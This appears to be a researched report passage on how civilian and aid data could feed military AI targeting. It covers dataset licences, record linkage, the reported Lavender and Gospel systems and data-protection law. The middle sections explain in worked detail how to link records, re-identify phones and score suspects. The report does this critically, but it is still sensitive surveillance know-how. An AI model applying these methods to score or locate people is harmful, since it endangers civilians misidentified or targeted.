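Dataset creators can attach a licence that limits how others use the data. Peng and colleagues compared the terms of several well-known datasets and found that most were meant to exclude businesses. The table also includes i-CIR, an image-search dataset with stricter terms, described in *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025).

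| Dataset | What the terms restrict | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Any use except non-commercial research; redistribution | Whether they cover trained models; 18 repositories offered such models under commercial licences |
| DukeMTMC | Commercial use | Government use, which is not commercial |
| ImageNet, a large set of labelled everyday pictures | Any use except non-commercial research and education | Commercial release of models trained on it |
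| i-CIR | Biometric or privacy-invasive uses, including in later works based on it | Military uses that do not involve identifying or tracking people |

A ban on commercial use does not prohibit military use, and a military university doing research may comply with it fully. The terms of the i-CIR dataset would rule out much more, because they forbid using the data to identify or profile anyone or to infer anyone's movements. They would still let an army train software to recognise bridges. To rule out all military use, a dataset's creator would have to prohibit it explicitly and extend the ban to models trained on the data. Peng and colleagues point to the Montreal Data License, a template that lets creators set conditions for models as well as data.

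Such a licence is an agreement between the creator and the user, so normally only the creator can enforce it. The people in the pictures are not parties to it. The creator would first have to discover the violation, and a finished model seldom shows what data it was trained on. One developer quoted by Peng and colleagues said it is "not that easy to prove" which pictures a product learned from. Another said that more or less everyone assumes data licences do not apply to models, because it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did".

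Dataset creators who gather material from the web have even less control over how their datasets are used. LAION-5B consists of links to five billion captioned pictures on other people's websites. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) cites the many models trained on it as proof that developers can use a public dataset regardless of its creators' intentions.

i-CIR's creators promise to investigate reports of misuse and revoke violators' access, but admit that a determined adversary could ignore the terms. Revoking access also does little to stop someone who already has a copy. Microsoft and Duke had standing to object when their datasets were used in surveillance research, but published accounts of the two cases describe closed websites and an apology and mention no legal action against anyone who had used the data.

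## How linked records become a suspicion score or a target

A model trained on strangers' photographs can help an army follow people it knows nothing about. To give a particular man a suspicion score, the army has to combine what different datasets contain about him. One may have his ID number, another may spell his name differently, and another may have only his phone's position. Record linkage means using software to decide which of these entries concern the same person. If the software matches him to the wrong entry, his score will be based partly on someone else's records.

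### Matching names and numbers

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the classic method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Software compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person is m, which is below 1 because people mistype numbers and change their names. The chance that it agrees when the records belong to different people is u, which is higher for common names than for rare ones. When a field agrees, the software adds this weight to the pair's total:

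weight = log₂(m/u)

A weight of 1 doubles the odds that the records match, and a weight of 2 quadruples them. When the records differ on a field, the software instead adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

Suppose an army has a suspect's details from a phone company and wants to find him in an aid register of about a million people. Before the army compares any records, the odds that a given entry is his are one to a million. The table uses invented values for m and u.

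| Field that agrees | m | u | Weight | Odds of a match afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common name | 0.9 | 0.01 | 6.5 | About 1 to 11,100 |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.02 | 5.6 | About 1 to 234 |
| ID number | 0.98 | 0.000001 | 19.9 | About 4,190 to 1 |

About 200 other people in the register would share the suspect's name and birth year, so a soldier who picked one of the matching entries would almost certainly pick the wrong man. The ID number leaves little doubt about which entry is his. A register with ID numbers, like WFP's in Gaza, is therefore much easier to join to a police or phone database than one without them.

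Adding up the weights assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently of one another, which is not true for relatives. Two brothers may share a surname, an address and a phone. If all three fields agree, the total looks like strong evidence that the records describe the same person, though it is little more than evidence that they come from the same family.

Fellegi and Sunter's method accepts pairs of records above one threshold, rejects pairs below another, and leaves the doubtful ones in between for a clerk to review. An aid agency that wrongly merges two brothers' records may deny one of them food until he complains, but he probably wouldn't find out in time to complain if an army confused him with his brother.

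### Linking a phone to a person

Phone locations can single out a person without a name or number. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Each data point showed which mast a phone had used and in which hour. Four random points distinguished 95 percent of the people from everyone else in the dataset, and two distinguished more than half. Making the times and places less precise reduced these shares only slowly.

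To identify the phone's user, an analyst needs another source that places a named person at some of the same points. Aid records could do this. A family's address suggests where its phone is at night, and a distribution list shows where a family member was on a given morning. The method would probably work less well in a crowded camp than in the study, because thousands of people there may use the same mast and seldom go anywhere else. An analyst would then need more points, or a more precise source such as the app data that brokers sell.

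### Learning a score from known militants

Once software has joined the records, it can turn each person's file into features, such as how often a phone contacts a suspect's phone or how many numbers its owner has used. A model usually learns which features distinguish militants from civilians by training on examples of both. But an army has no list of confirmed civilians, only a short list of people it believes to be militants and a very long list of people whose status it doesn't know.

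Positive-unlabelled learning is a technique for cases where there is a short list of known suspects and no labels for anyone else. The algorithm learns what distinguishes the people on the list from everyone else, then scores everyone else by how much they resemble the people on the list. Officers choose a threshold, and the software flags everyone above it.

The model estimates the chance that someone with certain features is on the list. To turn this into the chance that the person is a militant, engineers divide it by the share of all militants that the list contains. Suppose the list contains a tenth of all militants, and 6 percent of the people with some set of features are on it. Dividing 0.06 by 0.1 gives an estimate that 60 percent of the people with those features are militants.

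Scoring people by their similarity to known militants works only if the known militants are typical of all militants. They usually aren't, because intelligence services watch commanders more closely than recruits, and some recruits hardly use phones. The engineers also have to guess how many militants there are. They can measure how many known militants the model recovers, but somebody has to investigate the people it flags to find out how many are civilians.

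### Why a good test can flag mostly civilians

In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 2 percent, or 20,000, are militants. Software flags 90 percent of the militants, or 18,000 people. The number of civilians it also flags depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of the 980,000 civilians it mistakes for militants.

| False-alarm rate | Militants flagged | Civilians flagged | Militants as a share of those flagged |
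|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27 percent |
| 1 percent | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 18,000 | 1,960 | 90 percent |

All three versions catch 90 percent of the militants, so a seller could truthfully quote that figure for any of them. In the version that wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians, nearly three out of four people flagged are civilians, because civilians outnumber militants by 49 to 1.

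Lowering the threshold makes this worse. Suppose it raises the share of militants caught from 90 to 95 percent and the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent. The software then flags 1,000 more militants and 39,200 more civilians.

The same software would do much better on a smaller group with a higher share of militants. If half the people seen near a rocket launcher are militants, then even with a 5 percent false alarm rate, about 95 percent of the people it flags will be militants. A score can therefore help an analyst decide which existing suspect to investigate next, but still be a poor way to find suspects in a whole population.

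### How aid records would mislead a score

Aid records would add errors of their own, because a field that is good enough for delivering food may mislead an analyst who uses it to judge people. The cases below are hypothetical.

WFP needs a phone number that reaches the family, and a neighbour's number is enough. If three families on a street all give the number of the one man with a working phone, software might treat the families as a close group and attribute all their calls to him. If one family has a son in an armed group, the phone's owner would then seem to be in regular contact with a militant.

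One person often registers a whole household, so the record contains one phone and one account for perhaps seven people. Some people also register or collect food for people outside their household. A volunteer who fills in the form for forty elderly neighbours could be linked to forty households, and in a chart of contacts she might look like the organiser of a network.

Old addresses are the most obvious danger. Some entries in WFP's Gaza register were probably out of date, and a strike on an old address would hit whoever lives there now. People can also have good reasons to leave an entry wrong. A mother might keep a grown son on her form after he moves out so that she doesn't lose his ration, and the record would then place him in her home.

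Families who do update their addresses could also be at risk. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. In it, he suggests that repeatedly changing phones or addresses could count towards a person's suspicion score. In wartime Gaza, almost any family that had fled several times would fit this description. WFP asked on its form how many times people had moved since October 2023, so an honest answer could have raised a family's score.

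A man may be missing from the register because he belongs to an armed group and avoids giving his name, but also because he has money, has no phone signal or fears that the register will be used for military purposes. If known militants seldom register, software may learn to treat absence as suspicious and raise the scores of all these men. A planner who used the register to count the people in a building would also miss everyone who had not registered, and so underestimate how many people a strike would kill.

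WFP can correct many such mistakes by calling the family, but an intelligence service with a copy of the file can't readily call a suspect to check whose phone it is.

### Lavender

The best-known system for scoring people in a war is Israel's Lavender. Most of what outsiders know about its use comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

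In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that learns from known militants, rates other people by their similarity to them and flags those who score above a threshold. Human Rights Watch identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning and believes the system was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, describes Lavender as supervised learning, which trains only on labelled examples. Under either method, the scores depend on whom the army listed as militants.

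That list may have been a poor guide. One senior officer told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and did not know who they were. The known examples were therefore probably not typical of the junior militants Lavender was supposed to find. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the model learned to treat some ordinary patterns of civilian communication as signs of a militant.

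According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved its results for general use. The 90 percent is the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged, like the last column in the table of false alarms above. If it held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. That is less than 0.2 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million people, so a system with a very low false-alarm rate would still have listed thousands of civilians.

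The true number could well be higher. The sample came from one threshold, and the senior officer said that on days when they ran short of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He added that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the machine flagged police officers and civil defence staff. If the checkers counted such links to Hamas as correct, the 90 percent figure also overstates the share of flagged people who were fighters.

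The officers described errors much like the hypothetical ones in aid data. Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, or people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. The senior officer said most of its mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. In those cases the system linked the phone's history to the wrong person, though it may have classified the history itself correctly.

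Officers could have caught such mistakes by examining the evidence. The senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking that the person was a man, often by listening to the person's voice. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a wife using her husband's phone but not a brother using it. The check falls far short of the verification that the law of armed conflict requires before an attack.

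### From a person to a house

A suspicion score does not include the location an air force needs for a strike. Abraham's sources said that surveillance systems automatically linked people to their family homes. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked these people and sent an alert when they entered those homes. One officer said that he added about 1,200 people to the tracking on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that tracks people in this way, but did not confirm its technical details.

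Errors accumulate at each step. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 90 percent chance that the score identifies the right man, the same chance that the phone is his, and the same chance that he is at home when the bomb falls. If these chances are independent, all three are true only 73 percent of the time. Israeli soldiers have described such failures. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary of the same name, that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house.

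Human Rights Watch says phone locations are too imprecise for this purpose. People in a war lose or swap their phones, and mast data can only locate a phone roughly.

Similar problems affect an Israeli tool for monitoring evacuation, which used phone locations to estimate how many people were left in each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, or about 45 for every 100 people. After Israel cut the power lines, many phones must have run out of charge, so a block could look empty when it was still full of people.

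The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings rather than people as targets. According to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch, its categories include tunnels, suspected militants' family homes and "power targets". The reports describe power targets as civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Less is known about how the Gospel works, but Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same kind of machine learning as Lavender.

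### The military's account

Israel's armed forces, the IDF, deny that any of these tools choose targets. In an explanation last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes the Gospel as software that suggests which objects an analyst should examine more closely, and Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that connects intelligence about operatives in armed groups. Under the IDF's rules, an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. Under these rules, neither tool can be the only basis for a target. The IDF says the tools make analysts' work more precise and less prone to error.

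This may accurately describe the rules, but it does not settle the dispute, because Abraham's sources described what officers did under pressure in late 2023. The IDF went further in a reply to the Guardian, saying that it did not use any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with its own officer's lecture. Even if the lecture was about another tool and Lavender is only a database, the army had a system that did this in 2021, when, according to the lecture, it helped identify the commanders of Hamas missile squads. The IDF's statement can be true only if the army had stopped using that system or does not regard a likeness score as a prediction.

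The soldiers' accounts also have weaknesses, since the soldiers are anonymous and contradict one another in places. One told Abraham that large-scale strikes on junior militants ended after a week or two, but others said the army approved Lavender's lists after about two weeks and extended the home tracking to tens of thousands of people some weeks later. They also gave different figures, 15 and 20, for how many civilians the army allowed them to kill along with one junior militant.

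The *NAZA* documentary, based on interviews with 24 soldiers, adds detail but is not independent confirmation, because Abraham co-directed it and had already published some of the testimony. In October 2026 the military called the film manipulative and denied letting AI select targets. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the full reply. According to the Israeli newspaper Maariv, the Guardian, which produced the film, answered that the investigation was based on classified documents and more than 100 sources. If the Guardian published those documents, outsiders could check much of what is disputed.

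Senior Israeli commanders also debated the quality of AI-based intelligence and whether the tools' recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. This makes it harder to dismiss the complaints as coming from a few disaffected soldiers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

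Some of the officers defended the system, and one said that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair point about individual judgments made in grief. But people under the same pressure chose the threshold, defined who counted as a militant and decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable, and the software then applied their choices to everyone in Gaza.

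Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that human approval means little when an army produces targets by the thousand. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel is right that approving each strike separately can hide the total harm, but it is less certain that the bombing depended on AI. Ben Daniel recounts a published report that when the chief of staff said he had too few approved targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed as heavily without AI-generated target lists, though perhaps fewer officers would have been willing to approve the strikes.

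### Whether aid data is in these tools

None of these accounts shows that aid registration data has entered Lavender, the Gospel or "Where's Daddy?". The soldiers do not mention it. The IDF's list of intelligence sources includes satellite images, intercepted communications, informants, captured documents and open-source information, but not aid registers. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on Lavender, gives a longer list in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. It includes phone locations, video surveillance, payments and family relations, but not aid data.

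So the use of aid data in these tools is feared, but it has not been documented or even reported. The lists of inputs cannot rule it out, because the IDF presents its list as examples and Human Rights Watch says that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know its inputs. "Open-source information" could also include a stolen register if somebody posted it online. But the WFP records stolen in May 2026 cannot have contributed to the target lists of 2023. If Israel already has the phone locations and family ties on Rehak's list, an aid register would mostly add recent addresses, some of them wrong.

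Security agencies elsewhere reportedly use civilian records in this way. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI in state surveillance, compares Lavender with two police systems. Sfera, Moscow's face-recognition network, draws on passport and public-service databases, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang uses records of second-hand cars. People gave these details to get a passport or buy a car, much as families in Gaza gave their details to get food.

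The closest evidence from Gaza is data that Human Rights Watch found in May 2024 in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data included population figures for each of 620 blocks, consistent with a ten-year-old census, along with people's movements and the number of attacks. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm what the military used the data for, but it resembled press descriptions of the evacuation monitoring system. If planners used those figures to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, their estimates were based on where people had lived a decade earlier. The code also listed the surnames of the largest extended families in each block, which are not needed for a population count.

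## Purpose limitation in data-protection law, and its security exemptions

Purpose limitation is the main legal obstacle to giving an army a civilian register that it can use to score or find people. In the European Union the rule binds almost every charity, clinic and company that holds personal data, but armies and intelligence agencies can usually claim an exemption. The protection therefore depends largely on whether the organisation that collected the data must still obey the rule when a ministry asks for a copy.

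### The compatibility test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with those purposes (EUR-Lex, *General Data Protection Regulation*, 2016). A change of purpose can therefore be lawful, but Funta and Kohlenz (2026), writing about the GDPR and machine learning, describe the conditions as narrow.

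Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible. It does not rank them, and an organisation may have to consider others.

Suppose a charity based in an EU country vaccinates children abroad, in a region where its home country's troops are fighting an armed group. Its register contains each child's name, age, village and vaccines, and a parent's name and phone number. The home country's defence ministry asks for a copy so its software can compare the parents' numbers with those of suspected fighters. For contrast, the table also applies the test to army medics who want to stop a measles outbreak in the same villages.

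| Factor | Request to find fighters | Request to stop measles |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | None | Close, since both protect children from disease |
| Context, including people's relationship with the charity | Parents gave their details to a nurse and would not expect soldiers to search them | Parents might expect health workers to share such information, though perhaps not with an army |
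| Nature of the data | Health data about children, with their parents' phone numbers | The same register, but the medics need only the number of unvaccinated children in each village |
| Consequences for the people concerned | Arrest or an air strike, possibly on the wrong person | Fewer sick children |
| Safeguards | Removing names and numbers would defeat the purpose | The charity can send counts without names |

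All five factors count against the first request, so the charity would have to refuse it under this test. The medics' request would probably pass, because the test depends on the purpose and its consequences, not on whether the person asking is in the military. The charity should still consider what else the army could do with the counts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the test in *Case C-77/21* (2022), which concerned a Hungarian company that had copied customers' data into a second database to run tests and correct errors. The court looked for a specific, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes. It accepted that correcting errors could have such a link to serving the customers, but held that the company could not keep the copy once it had finished the tests. Searching vaccination records for fighters has no comparable link to vaccinating people.

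An organisation can skip the compatibility test if the people concerned consent to the new purpose. Consent must be free, specific and informed, and a parent waiting with a child at the only clinic in the district can hardly give it freely. The GDPR did not govern UNHCR's registration of the Rohingya, but consent from refugees who believed they needed a Smart Card to get food would not have met its standard either.

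Claiming a research purpose is a more promising way around the test. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with any original purpose if the organisation adds safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. Article 5 does not exclude military research, so a defence laboratory that wanted to use the register to train a model, not to look anyone up, could argue that it was doing science. It would still need a separate justification for using health data, which Article 9 otherwise prohibits. But its case would be much stronger than the ministry's case for obtaining phone numbers, even though the resulting model might endanger more people.

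### Exemptions for armies, intelligence agencies and police

Article 2(2) of the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so an intelligence analyst who already has the vaccination register can search it without applying the compatibility test. The article also excludes what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy, such as joint military missions. National law may impose its own limits in both cases.

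The Court of Justice reads this exclusion strictly. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points, it confined the exclusion to activities that protect national security or belong to the same category. A defence ministry is therefore not exempt from the GDPR because of its status alone, and must normally comply when it runs a staff canteen, for example.

Article 23 applies to organisations that remain under the GDPR. It lets governments protect national security or defence by passing laws that restrict people's rights, such as the right to learn who has their data or to object to its use. Such a law must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. Under the wording in IITR's *EU General Data Protection Regulation (EU GDPR) Article 23*, it can restrict the principles of Article 5 only where they correspond to the individual rights that Article 23 allows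 governments to restrict. A government could use Article 23 to stop the charity from telling parents about a transfer, but the article is a doubtful basis for abolishing purpose limitation itself.

In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément, researchers at the UN's disarmament institute, argue that governments must justify these exceptions case by case. They see a conflict between this requirement and military AI developers' demand for data in bulk. This is a good argument against a law that orders every clinic to send its records to the army, but it does not help once the data has reached an agency whose work falls under Article 2(2), because the agency needs no exception from a law that doesn't apply to it.

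The EU's separate data-protection law for police, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, lets them reuse data for a different policing purpose if a law authorises this and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. They don't have to show that the two purposes are compatible. EU legislators have also opened civilian databases to police. The EU started Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, in 2003 to work out which country should handle each asylum claim. In 2015, legislators openly authorised function creep by letting police search Eurodac when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes.

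### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risks, but Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. It also covers civilian software that an army adopts, with or without changes, according to the recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. An army could therefore use a face-recognition product outside the Act's rules even though the company sells the same product under them.

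Legislators justified excluding military AI from the AI Act partly by calling public international law the "more appropriate legal framework", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. International law governs attacks, but it has no detailed equivalent of the AI Act's rules on testing and documenting software before use.

The word "exclusively" leaves some room for the Act to apply. Afina and Grand-Clément point out that the Act covers a military system while it serves a civilian purpose such as disaster relief. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that other laws may limit the exclusion, and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. The GDPR is one such law. The exclusion applies to the ministry's software and does not permit the charity to supply that software with data.

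### The ministry's exemption and the charity's duty

The GDPR defines processing to include "disclosure by transmission", so a charity that sends its register to a ministry is processing the data. The charity needs its own legal justification, because the ministry's exemption covers only the ministry's processing.

The Court of Justice took a similar view in October 2020, in a case that the campaign group Privacy International had brought against British intelligence agencies. The agencies were obtaining bulk communications data from phone companies, and the British government argued that national security put this outside EU law. The court disagreed, because the companies had to process the data to hand it over. It ruled that governments could not require them to transmit everyone's data indiscriminately. The case was about separate EU rules on electronic communications, but the reasoning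 also fits a charity required to hand over data.

However, EU data-protection law does less to stop an army from taking data itself than from obtaining it by request. If soldiers seize the charity's laptop or tap its internet connection, nobody subject to the GDPR has disclosed anything, although the charity may have broken its duty to keep the data secure. Only national law and human rights law then restrict the army.

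A government can also remove the charity's duty by passing a law. Article 6(4) waives the compatibility test if EU or national law authorises the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect aims such as defence. The charity could challenge such a law in court as too broad. Without such a law, even an urgent letter from the ministry would not be enough.

A foreign ministry would have less legal power over the charity's head office. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a court or authority outside the EU can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, unless the GDPR allows the transfer on other grounds. But the foreign government may control the charity's visas, bank account and the roads to its clinics. In 2026, Israel's High Court had to interpret the GDPR in a case over aid workers' names.

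### Convention 108+

Convention 108+ is an updated version of a 1981 data-protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries outside the Council can also join the treaty. It contains the same rule on purpose limitation, but unlike the GDPR it does not exclude national security or defence from its scope. The 1981 treaty let states exempt whole categories of files by declaration, and the new version abolishes such declarations.

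A state can still make exceptions for defence under Article 11. It must set them out in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and show that they are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The exceptions can set aside purpose limitation, but not the requirement for a legal basis or the extra safeguards for health and biometric data. The state must also ensure independent and effective review of what the army and intelligence agencies do with the data.

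Under Convention 108+, the updated Council of Europe data-protection treaty, an army that linked a vaccination register to its phone records would have to explain the decision to a reviewer, which the GDPR does not require. But the treaty also lets states exempt security work from checks by the international committee that monitors compliance, and from several of the national regulator's usual powers. It opened for signature in 2018 and needs 38 ratifications to take effect, but in 2025 it was still a few short. The United States has not joined the original 1981 convention either.

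### British and American rules

After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 8A, which keeps the five factors but lists purposes that organisations must treat as compatible without weighing those factors. They include protecting children, collecting tax and complying with a legal obligation or court order, according to *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys. Ministers can extend the list. Kennedys warns that this makes it harder for people to foresee how organisations will use their data.

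Article 8A also accepts any use that another law authorises and that is necessary for certain public aims, such as public security. National security and defence are not among these aims, but they have a broader exemption in section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018, so their omission offers little protection against military reuse. Under section 26, anyone, including a charity, can disregard purpose limitation if national security or defence requires it, though they must still have a lawful basis. The 2025 Act makes that basis easier to establish, because it recognises defence as an interest that organisations need not balance against people's rights.

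A British charity that received the ministry's request would therefore be in a weaker position than one in the EU. It could still refuse, because the exemption permits sharing but does not require it. But it could not say with confidence that sharing would be illegal. A minister can certify that national security requires the exemption, and the certificate is conclusive evidence of this unless a tribunal overturns it.

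The 2025 Act is stricter about data collected with consent. Organisations can use most of the listed grounds for reusing such data only if they cannot reasonably be expected to ask for consent again. In a war zone, a ministry could easily argue that a charity had no way to find thousands of parents and ask them.

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its health-privacy rules, issued under HIPAA, a 1996 law, cover insurers and most doctors and hospitals. The rules allow them, but do not require them, to give patient records to authorised federal officials for lawful intelligence and other national-security work, without the patient's permission or a court order. Patients can ask for a list of those who have received their records, but the list does not have to include these disclosures.

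HIPAA would probably not cover an American charity running free vaccinations abroad, because it applies only to providers that handle billing and similar transactions electronically. The Federal Trade Commission, which acted against location-data brokers, generally has no power over non-profits. The charity's promises to parents might bind it morally and through its contracts with donors, but no federal privacy law would require it to apply a compatibility test.

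The Privacy Act of 1974 applies a kind of purpose limitation to federal agencies. An agency needs a person's written consent to disclose a record about them, unless an exception applies. The widest exception is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency announces its routine uses in advance and invites comments.

Under the US Privacy Act, agencies write their own notices of how they may share personal records. They often describe compatible uses broadly, and courts can reject uses they find incompatible. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), navy investigators had sent a reservist's file to his civilian employer. An appeals court ruled that the purpose of disclosing a record must converge to a meaningful degree with the purpose of collecting it. But the act protects mainly American citizens and permanent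 residents. Most refugees whose fingerprints UNHCR sends to Homeland Security are neither, so they could not use the act to challenge a search by the Defense Department.

### Health records and weapons development

The EU's European Health Data Space regulation will let researchers, companies and public bodies apply for data that hospitals and others collected to care for patients. Article 54 prohibits anyone who obtains data this way from using it to develop harmful products, expressly including "weaponry" alongside illicit drugs and tobacco.

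The ban covers more than weapons. Article 53 allows six purposes, such as public health, teaching and research that improves care. TEHDAS2's *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026), advice for the authorities that will decide on applications, treats this list as complete, so any other use is illegal even if Article 54 does not mention it. Training an algorithm is allowed only if it serves health research. Article 54 also bars decisions that harm a person or group, whether software or a human makes them, which would rule out using the data to score suspects.

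A secure system backs up these rules. Approved users work with the records inside it, and it logs what they do and lets them take out only non-personal results. These controls are much stronger than any shown to exist in WFP's contract with Palantir. However, a trained model might still pass as a non-personal result and so be taken out, and a model that predicts which blast wounds are fatal could interest weapons designers as much as surgeons.

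TEHDAS2 advises authorities to consider such foreseeable later uses and to be cautious if credible doubts remain. It also acknowledges that applicants will rarely admit to a prohibited purpose. Authorities may discover harmful decisions only through later checks or the press, when "the harm for the affected individuals or groups is already done". Its worked examples of harmful products cover smoking, vaping and gambling, but not weapons.

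The regulation also leaves open other ways to obtain the same records. It does not affect national laws that give public bodies access to health data, or private agreements between a hospital and a company. Like the GDPR, it does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law. An army hospital and a university could still share data under a contract, subject to the GDPR.

Authorities must consider risks to national defence before granting access, but this requirement mainly protects the state. It could, for example, stop a foreign company from studying soldiers' health, but it would not protect a civilian whose own government wants the data.

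The rules on reuse will apply only from March 2029, according to Mondaq's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that information would no longer count as personal data for an organisation that lacks reasonable means to identify the person. This could have mattered a great deal for military reuse, because a broker that held only phones' identifiers and movements could have claimed that the GDPR did not apply to it, even if its customers had other data that could identify the phones' owners.

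Member states resisted the new definition of personal data. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early compromise that dropped both this definition and a proposed definition of scientific research. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for replacing names with codes.

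The position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. The Austrian privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes for AI". The change could affect armies indirectly, because the commercial models they buy would be trained on more of Europeans' data. The accounts of the negotiations describe no change to the exemptions for defence and national security.

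None of this is law yet. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Changes to the AI Act moved faster. EUR-Lex's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 2026, is already in force and simplifies how organisations apply the Act.

### Why UN agencies and the ICRC stand apart

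UN agencies hold some of the world's most sensitive registers, but countries can hardly enforce their data-protection laws against these agencies. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from lawsuits and court orders unless it waives its immunity. Governments may not search or confiscate UN property, and UN archives are inviolable wherever they are. WFP and UNHCR share these protections.

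The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, but it has agreements with many governments that give it immunities. International courts also respect its confidentiality. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to hear a former ICRC interpreter as a witness, because the ICRC had a right not to disclose what its staff learned in their work. Most other charities have no comparable protection, so a government can use its ordinary courts and police to demand their files.

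Immunity means that even a judge's warrant would not entitle the Bangladeshi police to search UNHCR's own records of the Rohingya. But it could not protect the copy that UNHCR had already given to Bangladesh, and it does not stop thieves, as WFP found in May 2026. The protection of data on a supplier's computers is harder to assess because, although the UN's property is immune whoever holds it, the supplier might obey a secret order from its own government without telling the UN.

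This protection has a drawback for the people in the registers, who cannot take the agency to court either. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 and thousands of people died, victims sued in New York. An American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016 without deciding whether the UN had been negligent. A refugee whose data reached the wrong government would face the same obstacle.

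Agencies with legal immunity instead write and enforce their own data-protection rules. In 2018 the UN's organisations adopted common privacy principles, including purpose limitation, and the ICRC has detailed rules of its own. The weakness of this system is the lack of outside supervision. When UNHCR did not carry out the full impact assessment that its own policy required for the Rohingya registration, no regulator could order it to do one or fine it, whereas a regulator could have done both to a charity in the EU.

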